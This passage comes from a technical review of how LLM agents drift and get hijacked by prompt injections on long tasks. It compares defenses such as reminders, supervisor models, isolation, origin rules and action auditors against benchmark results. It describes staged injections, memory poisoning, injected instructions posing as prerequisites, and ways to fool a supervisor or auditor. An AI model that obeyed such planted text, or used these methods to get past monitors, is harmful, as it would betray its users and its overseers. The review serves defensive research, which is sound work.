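| Qwen2 7B | 6.82, 6.38 (−6%) | 2.86, 3.38 (+18%) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 6.88, 6.07 (−12%) | 2.69, 3.42 (+27%) |

The averages include the turns before the first reminder, so they probably understate its immediate effect. Divergence usually dropped right after a reminder, but in some cases it rose again later.

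The size of the benefit is uncertain. Another table in the paper gives Llama 3.1 8B a judge's score of 4.1 without reminders and 4.6 with them, but the paper doesn't explain why both scores are so much higher. In the eight-turn rewriting task, with reminders at turns 3 and 6, the estimated stable level of divergence fell from 1.8 to 0.6 for GPT-4.1 and from 20.4 to 17.6 for Llama 3.1 8B, but rose from 14.8 to 15.7 for Llama 3.1 70B.

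Newer models may benefit less from a reminder of the goal. In *3D GameDev Arena* (2026), agents made around a thousand model calls to build a browser game, with several compactions, and none drifted from the goal. Kimi K3 scored 96.1% for keeping to the task, and 99.3% when the testers excluded violations of rules about how to work. Most of its lapses therefore concerned those rules, which summaries also tend to lose. A useful reminder may need to repeat the user's conditions as well as the goal.

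### Reminders under attack

The main comparison comes from AgentLAB, where Jiang and colleagues tested two defenses. One repeated the user's request at every round of interaction, and the other used a detector, a small model trained to spot malicious instructions in tool results. Each cell gives the attack success rate with no defense, with the repeated request and with the detector, in that order.

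| Model | Objective drifting | Memory poisoning | Staged task injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 92.2%, 69.0%, 25.3% | 48.0%, 32.4%, 41.2% | 93.1%, 95.1%, 6.9% |
| Llama 3.1 | 67.4%, 37.9%, 19.8% | 34.6%, 24.3%, 30.9% | 86.8%, 68.1%, 35.4% |
| GPT-4o | 79.2%, 51.7%, 13.3% | 63.3%, 56.8%, 31.6% | 79.9%, 66.7%, 12.7% |
| GPT-5.1 | 73.7%, 31.0%, 7.8% | 51.3%, 27.0%, 38.5% | 21.5%, 20.8%, 2.8% |
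| Gemini 3 Flash | 15.8%, 10.3%, 15.8% | 67.3%, 43.2%, 55.1% | 43.1%, 31.9%, 13.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.3%, 0.0%, 5.3% | 38.8%, 8.1%, 32.7% | 0.0%, 0.0%, 0.0% |
| Average | 55.6%, 33.3%, 14.6% | 50.6%, 32.0%, 38.3% | 54.1%, 47.1%, 11.9% |

Repeating the request reduced the success of objective drifting by 40% on average, and by more than half for GPT-5.1. It reduced the success of staged injection by only 13%. Llama 3.1, GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Flash improved by 11 to 19 percentage points, but GPT-5.1 barely changed and Qwen 3 got slightly worse.

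The changes for GPT-5.1 and Qwen 3 could easily be due to chance. The injection rates are consistent with 144 test cases per model, which would mean that GPT-5.1 obeyed in 30 cases instead of 31 and Qwen 3 in 137 instead of 134. For objective drifting, the rates with reminders all correspond to whole numbers of cases out of 29, but several of the rates without reminders do not, so Jiang and colleagues may have tested the reminder on fewer cases. With 29 cases, the 95% confidence interval for GPT-5.1's rate of 31.0% would be about 17% to 49%, still well below 73.7%.

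On average, the detector worked better than the reminder against both of these attacks. But against memory poisoning, the reminder worked better for five of the six models. The poisoned memories look like notes about the user's preferences, so a detector of malicious instructions may miss them. The comparison measures only attack success, not how much either defense interferes with the agent's work.

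Reminders also had uneven effects when the attacker was the user. Jiang and colleagues added a safety reminder to the system prompt, which lowered the average success rate of intent hijacking from 56% to 24%, but that of tool chaining only from 91% to 72%. A general reminder may not help the agent decide which of several harmless-looking actions to refuse.

In *RAISED*, Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues (2026) tested repeating the user's request after the untrusted content as a defense against fixed injections. The table shows the attack success rates without and with the repetition.

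| Benchmark | Average steps per task | Gemma 4 12B | Nemotron 3 Nano 30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| InjecAgent | 1 | 1.0%, 0.0% | 26.7%, 7.0% |
| AgentDojo | 3.49 | 39.5%, 34.1% | 11.7%, 6.3% |
| AgentDyn | 7.10 | 53.4%, 56.1% | 17.6%, 11.9% |

For Nemotron, repetition cut successful attacks by 74% on InjecAgent, the one-step benchmark, by 46% on AgentDojo and by 32% on AgentDyn. Reminders may therefore help less on longer tasks, though the benchmarks also differ in other ways. Dhouib and colleagues got much better results by training the models to respond as if the injection were absent, which brought attack success below 2% on all three benchmarks, except for Nemotron's 3.5% on InjecAgent.

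Repeating the user's request also lowered some scores when there was no attack. On BFCL, a test of tool use over several turns, Gemma's score fell from 57.0 to 33.0 and Nemotron's from 30.0 to 19.0. Nemotron's score on a set of office tasks fell from 21.3 to 12.9, while some other scores hardly changed. This may be because agents mistake the repeated request for a new one and redo work they have already done.

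### Why an injected task can survive a reminder

An agent can obey an injection while still pursuing the user's goal, if it mistakes the injected instruction for a step toward that goal. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) gives this explanation for a successful attack on an agent that had the user's request repeated to it. Repeating the request only emphasizes the user's task, so the agent may still follow an instruction presented as a prerequisite for that task. If a seller's page claims that buyers must send their other quotes for "price matching" before ordering, a reminder to order 2,000 boxes may even give the agent a reason to comply.

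In *INFUSE*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) saw this behavior in GPT-5. Across 40 command-line tasks with various injections, the attack succeeded in 26.3% of runs, and the agent often treated the injected instructions as legitimate prerequisites. It also completed the user's task in 94.3% of attacked runs. Even if the attack succeeded in every run that left the user's task unfinished, GPT-5 must have done both tasks in at least 20.6% of runs, which is at least 78% of the successful attacks.

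This supports the idea that a reminder helps when an agent has lost track of the user's goal, but does little against an injected instruction that seems to serve that goal. This is still an interpretation, because no published study appears to have compared injections that pose as part of the user's task with ones that don't, each with and without a reminder. AgentLAB's results may also have another cause. Some of its staged injections imitate the markers that open a user's turn, so an agent might mistake them for additional requests from the user, and repeating the first request would not contradict them.

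Telling the agent what to distrust may help more than reminding it of the user's goal. Nguyen and colleagues put explicit warnings about injections in the prompt and tested them on some of the tasks where agents were most vulnerable. The average attack success rate fell from 58.2% to 14.3%. The share of user tasks completed rose by 42 percentage points for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite but fell by 17 for Gemma 3 12B, so the effect on ordinary work depends heavily on the model.

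### A second model that watches and corrects

*Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* describes a supervisor that corrects a search agent in two stages:

1. At each step, the supervisor reads the question and the agent's history, then estimates whether intervening now would change the outcome. This takes about 0.3 seconds.
2. If the estimate is high enough, it works out what is going wrong and writes a note of one to three sentences. This takes about 30 seconds and 1,800 tokens. The agent sees the note only for its next action.

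The researchers trained the supervisor by going back to intermediate points in earlier runs, trying four notes at each, and comparing the results with runs that continued without a note. They also tested having a second model write a plan at the start, which the agent kept in view, and checking the finished answer. The table shows the average score on seven question-answering benchmarks, where 100 means every answer matches the correct one word for word.

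| Supervision | Score, untrained | Score, trained | Agent's turns per task, trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.7 | – | 6.4 |
| Plan at the start | 43.7 | 45.9 | 8.8 |
| Check at the end | 41.6 | 44.9 | 6.8 |
| Notes during the task | 44.5 | 49.4 | 6.2 |

The trained supervisor raised the score by 6.66 points with an average of 0.93 notes per task, which added about half a minute. Intervening at the highest frequency raised the score by 17.11 points, but a note at every turn would add about three minutes to a six-turn task.

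Poor supervision can be worse than none. In a team of five agents, an untrained supervisor that reviewed every handoff lowered the score by 7.14 points and increased the number of turns from 9.2 to 24.1. After training, it raised the score by 5.34 points.

Some of these gains may come from better search ideas rather than from correcting drift. The supervisor ran on a newer and stronger model than the agent, and its instructions were to be specific, for example by naming the exact search to run. The tests measured only the agent's answers, so they don't show how closely it kept to its goal.

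In *Remember When It Matters*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a second model only to give reminders. This model, Claude Opus 4.6, kept a list of requirements, facts and failed attempts, and at each step it either reminded the agent of something or stayed silent. The reminders raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's completion rate from 37.6% to 45.9% on command-line tasks and from 55.0% to 61.8% on customer-service tasks. When the agent also ran on Opus 4.6, the gains were only 2.4 percentage points on command-line tasks, or two tasks out of 85, and 2.5 points on customer-service tasks.

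In one customer-service case, a customer claimed to have Gold status, but the airline's records listed them as an ordinary member. Without reminders, the agent paid compensation based on this claim. With reminders from the second model, it relied on the records. This resembles resistance to manipulation, although the false claim came from the user rather than a web page. Some other reminders stated guesses too confidently or raised needless concerns that led to extra checks.

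A supervisor also gives an attacker another target, because it reads the same history as the agent, including any injection. If the injection works on the supervisor, the supervisor may pass the attacker's instruction to the agent in a note, which the agent has been prompted to follow. None of these studies tested whether this happens.

### How often to remind

A single reminder can wear off. Suppose a reminder halved drift from 0.25 to 0.125 in the simple model from the previous section, with a = 0.2 and b = 0.05. Drift would be back up to 0.21 five steps later.

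*Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) found a similar pattern in conversations where models had to stay in character. With one type of reminder, the score fell by an average of 4.77 points from one check to the next when there was no reminder between them, and by 0.55 points when there was. Some of this difference comes from the start of the conversation, before any reminder. Giving five reminders instead of three slowed the overall decline only from 2.66 to 2.40 points per step, and the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of frequency.

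*Cadence* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) varied how often a second model advised a coding agent on 300 software problems. The agent had failed 155 of them when working alone. It solved 23.9% of those with advice every 3 steps and 14.2% with advice every 15 steps. Of the problems it had solved alone, it again solved at least 88% at every interval. More frequent advice therefore helped mainly on the problems the agent had failed alone, but it raised token use on those from 0.49 to 0.70 million per problem.

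Wang and colleagues then built a supervisor that checks less often while the work is going well and more often after a serious mistake. It can also reject an action before the agent carries it out. With this supervisor, an agent running on Gemini 2.5 Flash used fewer tokens and solved 42.3% of the problems, up from 17.0% without it. Having the supervisor check every 5 steps instead worked about as well (42.0%) but used 17% more tokens. The gain was only 4.7 percentage points for GPT-5-mini, which was already much better at the task.

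In the study by Wu and colleagues, the agent completed almost the same share of tasks whether the second model had to remind it at every step (61.5%) or could choose to stay silent (61.2%).

### When the user changes the goal

Reminders can also keep an agent working toward a goal the user has given up. Suppose the manager writes halfway through the task that delivery within three weeks is fine after all. If the scaffold keeps repeating the original request, the agent will see the old two-week limit after every page. Such changes are a normal part of long tasks. *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026), a benchmark for web agents, points out that users naturally want to look at partial results, correct errors and revise their goals along the way.

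In the rewriting task used by Dongre and colleagues, the reminder restated the original rules after the user had asked for changes. The researchers counted a return to those rules as an improvement, but in ordinary use, the user might really want the changes.

Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When Users Change Their Minds*, measured how much abandoned requests still affect an agent. They rewrote 125 tasks as conversations in which the user replaced or withdrew some requirements before arriving at the same final task. Eight recent models completely solved 58% to 64% of the tasks when given the final version directly, but only 18% to 26% after the conversations with the most changes. Length alone doesn't explain the drop. In a separate comparison, the average score was 0.778 for a single message, 0.734 for a conversation without changes, and 0.469 for a conversation of the same length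 with changes.

They then had a second model keep a list of the requirements still in force and give it to the agent. This raised the average score from 0.367 to 0.467. A perfectly accurate list raised it to 0.549, which closed only 44% of the gap to the single-message score. So even a correct reminder may not fully offset the effect of old requests that remain in the history.

Plans can also go out of date. In *3D GameDev Arena*, GPT-6.1 Sol's adherence to its initial plan fell from 100% to 91.4% late in the largest builds, but nearly all the work outside the plan still served the goal, usually by adding game features approved after the agent wrote the plan. A supervisor that enforced the first plan would have treated much of this useful work as drift.

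A good reminder therefore has to keep up with the user's current goal, so the scaffold needs a rule for whose messages can change that goal. If text on a seller's page could update the list of requirements, an attacker would only have to plant a false change once, and the scaffold would repeat it to the agent at every step.

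## Limiting what untrusted text can accumulate and control

A reminder leaves the sellers' text in the context and relies on the agent to weigh it correctly. Other defenses remove the text after a few steps, keep it away from the agent that makes the decisions, limit which values it can supply, or check important actions before they happen. Rules on where a value may come from have produced the strongest result so far, stopping every staged injection in a test on three models. But those rules also refuse some legitimate payments, and they can't stop an attack that only persuades the agent to choose badly among permitted options.

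### A shorter visible history

Sinha and colleagues tried a sliding window as a remedy for self-conditioning, in which a model's earlier errors make new ones more likely. The scaffold keeps only the N most recent exchanges in the context, dropping the oldest each time it adds a new one. Gemma 3 12B kept its running total correct for longer with smaller windows. The paper plots this gain but gives no figures for it.

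The window suited this task because each new total depends only on the last total and the current word. But in the supplier task, the agent has to compare the price on page 40 with the one on page 3. With a window of ten pages, it would choose among only the last ten sellers. The scaffold would also have to keep the manager's request outside the window, or the agent would soon lose the request too.

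This test included no attacks, but a window should also limit how long an injection stays in the agent's context. If the agent reads the hidden line at step 12 of 50, the line stays in context for the next 38 choices, or for only five with a five-step window. If the agent had, for illustration, an independent 1% chance of obeying at each choice, the window would cut the risk from 32% to 5%. The real benefit would probably be smaller, because an agent that has ignored a line once is likely to ignore it again. A window also doesn't help when an agent obeys at once, as agents often did in the tests by Jia and colleagues.

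To compare all forty sellers, the agent would have to take notes, and those notes can carry the attacker's claim past the window. An entry such as "seller 12, already approved" no longer looks like text from a stranger. *ClawMMU* (2026) describes the same problem in long-term memory, where a poisoned entry can pass through several summaries until it reads like the agent's own notes. A window on the conversation also doesn't cover memory files, and Gadgil and colleagues found that agents often leave instructions there they have refused to follow.

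### Keeping raw pages out of the main context

In *AgentSys*, Wen, Xiao and colleagues (2026) go further and keep raw tool results away from the main agent. They first measured how the success rate of injections against an undefended GPT-4o-mini on AgentDojo varied with the tool call that returned them.

| Tool calls in the task | First call | Second call | Third call | Fourth call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
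| 2 | 15.87% | 0% | – | – |
| 3 | 40.26% | 35.00% | 0% | – |
| 4 | 60.53% | 15.38% | 5.88% | 0% |

The paper treats this as evidence that an early injection does more harm in a longer task because the agent processes it again at every step. But the zeros at the last call suggest another explanation. Obeying an injection usually takes a further tool call, so if the task lengths were measured from the attacked runs, an injection in the last result cannot have succeeded. Successful attacks would also have lengthened their own runs, which would account for part of the rise from 16% to 61%. The paper defines length as the number of calls a task requires, which would avoid this problem but makes the zeros harder to explain.

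Their defense works like this:

1. Before calling a tool, the main agent writes down which fields it wants back and of what type, such as the seller's name (text), the price per box (a number) and the delivery time (a number).
2. The tool runs, and a temporary worker agent receives the raw result. The worker does not see the user's request or the main agent's history.
3. The worker fills in the fields. If it wants to use another tool that can change something, a separate model compares that call with the user's request and the list of earlier calls. This model never sees the raw page.
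4. If the model refuses the call, another one deletes instruction-like passages from the page, and the worker starts again, up to a fixed number of times.
5. The main agent receives only the completed fields, and the scaffold discards the worker's context.

In the supplier task, the hidden line would reach a worker that isn't responsible for placing the order. Forty workers would still read forty pages, so the system as a whole would encounter just as many injections. But the main agent would be less exposed to them, and each injection could influence the task for less time.

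| Setup | Attack success rate | Tasks completed without attack |
|---|---|---|
| No defense | 30.66% | 63.54% |
| Isolation only | 2.19% | 56.10% |
| Call checks and page cleaning only | 8.62% | 62.49% |
| Full system | 0.78% | 64.36% |

Isolation alone removed most of the risk. In the same test, repeating the user's request lowered the attack success rate only to 14.69%. The full system used about four times as many tokens as the undefended agent (3.25 million versus 0.82 million).

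No attack on the full system succeeded in tasks with four or more tool calls, which is encouraging. But the reported rates are consistent with only about six successful attacks in the whole benchmark, so it could partly be luck that none succeeded in the longer tasks.

For ordinary work, Wen and colleagues report 39.78% for tasks with up to three tool calls and 24.58% for longer ones. These figures add up to the overall 64.36%, so they are shares of all tasks, not success rates within each group. Comparisons between systems still hold, and the defended agent completed 29% more long tasks than the undefended one and 11% fewer short ones. A shorter context may therefore help with long tasks even when nobody is attacking.

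Attackers can still pass instructions through text fields, because the scaffold checks only that the worker's answer is valid JSON. One attack told the worker to add an extra field containing the attacker's text, which raised the success rate to 1.43%. An automated attacker that revised its injections after each failure succeeded 2.06% of the time overall and 6.94% of the time in banking tasks. Attackers can pass false data without any of these techniques, since a false price is still a valid number.

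The main agent also has to specify in advance what information it needs. If it requests only name, price and delivery time, it will miss that the cheapest seller has a minimum order of 5,000 boxes.

### Rules on where a value may come from

Ma, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *ROPE*, let the agent read everything but restrict what it can do with what it has read. To send money to an attacker, an agent needs an account number, and to leak a file it needs an address. ROPE checks where such values came from:

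1. For each set of tools, developers list every tool that changes something or sends data out, together with the inputs that could do harm, such as the recipient of a payment. Each of these inputs gets a default rule.
2. When a task begins, a model reads the user's request and trusted account details, but no outside text. It notes which sources the user named and adapts the rules to the task.
3. As the agent works, a program records the origin of each tool result, using data from the platform such as an email's verified sender. It ignores what the text says about itself.
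4. Before a listed tool runs, the program looks for each guarded value in the sources that its rule accepts. If the whole value does not appear there, the program blocks the call.

A rule can accept the user's request, authenticated messages from people the user named, or the user's records. In an order history, for instance, product numbers count as the user's records but sellers' descriptions do not. Such a rule never accepts web pages and files without a verified author, even if the user told the agent to read them.

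No language model takes part in the last two steps, so rewording an injection can't change the decision about a given value. Spreading the attack over many steps doesn't help either, since the account number still comes from the attacker's text. An attacker might try to hide the number's origin by getting the agent to save it as a contact and pay that contact later. ROPE therefore requires any value the agent writes into a trusted record to pass a rule at least as strict as the ones that govern its later use. Ma and colleagues prove that a value found only in text an attacker could write can't reach an input guarded this way. The proof assumes that the platform's labels are accurate and that the list of risky inputs is complete.

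The table compares agents without and with ROPE. The second column uses AgentLAB's staged injections, and the other two use AgentDyn.

| Model | Success of staged injections | Success of AgentDyn's injections | AgentDyn tasks completed without attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 71.0%, 0.0% | 49.6%, 0.3% | 46.7%, 36.7% |
| GPT-4o | Not tested | 37.4%, 0.3% | 53.3%, 45.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 28.7%, 0.0% | 50.8%, 0.3% | 36.7%, 21.7% |
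| Qwen3 235B | 69.8%, 0.0% | 61.8%, 0.2% | 65.0%, 45.0% |

Each model faced about 250 staged attacks, so these zeros are still compatible with a true success rate of around 1%. On AgentDyn, agents with ROPE completed 59% to 84% as many tasks as agents without it.

Most of the actions ROPE blocked in harmless runs needed a value that appeared only in text an attacker could have written. Of 411 harmless runs across two benchmarks, 215 failed. ROPE had blocked something in 96 of the failed runs, and in 83 of those 96 the needed value appeared only in such text. For example, one user asked the agent to fetch an electricity bill from the company's website and pay it. The account number appeared only in the bill, so ROPE blocked the payment, as it would have if the number had been forged.

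*Securing Agentic AI* (2026) argues that existing techniques for separating data from control stop single-step injections but not attacks that persist over many steps. ROPE's results suggest that origin rules can do better within one episode. Protecting later sessions is harder because, according to *ClawMMU*, agents' memory systems do not track where an entry came from. If a saved account number has no label showing its origin, a scaffold can treat it as untrusted, which prevents the agent from using it for payments, or as the firm's own record, which lets an attacker's number through.

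### Attacks that need no outside value

Fifty-one ordinary injections still succeeded against ROPE across both benchmarks and all the models. In 23 cases, the agent's answer to the user recommended the attacker's hotel. In 21, the agent sent harmful content to a legitimate recipient, such as a phishing link to a colleague the user had asked it to write to. In the other 7, the user had left a sensitive value to be determined entirely by outside text.

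The supplier task leaves room for similar attacks. If the manager has approved three sellers, the hidden line can still sway the choice among them. One of those sellers could also ask for the rival quotes, which would go to a permitted address. ROPE also has no good way to check numbers the agent calculates, so an inflated quantity might pass.

Forty pages of praise for premium boxes would not need to supply any new value either. Ma and colleagues tested only AgentLAB's staged injections, not its objective drifting or memory poisoning. The 0% result therefore provides little evidence about attacks that gradually change what the agent is trying to achieve.

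### Checking an action before it takes effect

*Blocking at the Boundary* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack in which every value is genuine. An agent that handles refunds for a shop reads a false note saying that an earlier refund never reached the customer. It checks the order, amount and payee against the shop's records, finds that they match, and pays $3,612.59 a second time. An origin rule that accepts the shop's own records would allow this payment, because only the reason for it is false.

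Their auditor, a language model with some supporting code, examines the reason as well. It reviews an action just before the agent changes something that lasts, sends something out or delivers its final result. The agent can read pages without a check. For each reviewed action, the auditor works as follows:

1. It lists the sources the agent has seen and extracts what the user asked for.
2. It splits the action into parts, such as the operation, the recipient and the amount. For each part, it looks for the passage that supplied the value and the passage that led the agent to choose it.
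3. It judges whether the user's request justifies that influence, whether other evidence contradicts the passage, and whether the effect matters.
4. It blocks the action if outside text had an unjustified and important effect on it, and that text either steered the agent without authority or conflicts with other evidence.

The code confirms that the quoted passages exist, but the judgments in the third step are the model's own.

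To test the auditor, Liu and colleagues recorded 320 harmless runs by each of two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, on work such as refunds, email and code review. Another model studied these runs and designed attacks for them, using 42 combinations of an attack goal, such as exposing data, and an entry point, such as a tool description or the agent's memory. Liu and colleagues kept only the attacks that worked, 479 in all, so the test doesn't measure how often such attacks succeed. The runs averaged about 25 tool calls, and 87% of the attacks took at least three steps.

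| Auditor's model | Agent | Harmful actions blocked | Other actions wrongly blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Claude Code | 86.1% | 6.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Codex | 86.0% | 7.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | Claude Code | 88.9% | 21.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | Codex | 67.9% | 14.0% |

A cruder rule that blocked any action influenced by text an attacker could reach would have stopped 84% to 100% of the legitimate actions. Agents depend on outside text for nearly everything they do, so the auditor has to judge how they used it.

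With Claude Sonnet 5, the auditor interrupted 5% to 7% of the harmless runs that contained an action it could interrupt, and it withheld the finished result in 8% to 14% of harmless runs. The auditor doesn't check reading, so these false alarms grow with the number of lasting actions, not the number of pages. The supplier task might have three such actions, say two emails and the order. If the auditor's errors were independent, at 6.0% to 7.7% per action it would wrongly stop at least one of the three in 17% to 21% of harmless runs. The page detector that Chen and colleagues tested has a similar error rate but checks every page, so it would raise a false alarm in nearly every run.

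The auditor did worst on code review, where it blocked 33% to 78% of the harmful actions. It often failed to connect a final message with a report that the attacker had already corrupted. It can also miss steering text that looks like ordinary data, unless something in the history contradicts it. For example, a false claim that a seller is already approved might pass if the agent's history contains no list of approved sellers.

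These figures come from replaying recorded runs, so they don't show whether an agent would cause the same harm another way after being blocked, or whether a user who sees many false alarms would start approving everything.

### The four defenses on the supplier task

| Defense | What it reduces | What happens to the hidden line | What still gets through | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sliding window | How long planted text has influence | It drops out after a few steps | An order placed at once, claims copied into notes | The agent loses earlier prices |
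| Isolation | The main agent's exposure | It stays with a worker | False prices, instructions in text fields | About four times the tokens |
| Origin rules | Harm from an agent that obeys | It cannot supply a new account number | A bad choice among approved sellers | Refused payments to new sellers |
| Action check | Harm from an agent that obeys | The auditor may block the order | About one harmful action in seven | Blocks on legitimate orders |

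Most of these defenses reduce the risk from each page, but the total risk still grows with the length of the task. On AgentDojo, isolation alone made attacks about 14 times less likely to succeed. If the same factor held for purchasing, an agent could read about 14 times as many pages for the same total risk, as long as that risk is small. An origin rule blocks one kind of attack at any task length, but only for the inputs it covers. For example, it rejects an account number from a stranger's page whether the agent finds it on page 4 or page 400.

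The manager could avoid many of ROPE's refusals by keeping a list of approved sellers and their account numbers in the firm's records. The agent could then pay any of them without asking, but it would need the manager's confirmation before buying from a cheaper seller not on the list. An action check could catch some of what the origin rule misses, such as an order based on a false claim about an approved seller. Liu and colleagues recommend adding their check to isolation and permission limits, though they did not test the combination.

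### Long tasks and attackers who adapt

| Defense | Length of the test tasks | Staged attacks | Attacks revised against the defense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sliding window | Running totals over many turns | None | None |
| Isolation | About half had three tool calls or fewer | None | Up to 2.06% succeeded |
| Origin rules | 7.10 steps on average in AgentDyn | None succeeded | Added at most 0.4 points on AgentDojo |
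| Action check | About 25 tool calls | 86% of harmful actions blocked with Claude Sonnet 5 | None |

None of these tests combined long tasks with an attacker who revises a staged attack after seeing how the defense responds. The tests of ROPE used staged attacks from AgentLAB's released cases and, separately, single injections that an automated attacker revised over six rounds. Six rounds is a short search compared with the 64 attempts in the browser tests by Chen and colleagues. More rounds should not help an attacker get a foreign account number past ROPE, but they could produce more persuasive text for the inputs it does not guard.

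The action check may be more vulnerable to such an attacker, because its model reads the same planted text as the agent. Liu and colleagues fixed every attack before the run and excluded attacks on the auditor. A seller who knew about the check could write a line meant to make both models treat the order as justified.
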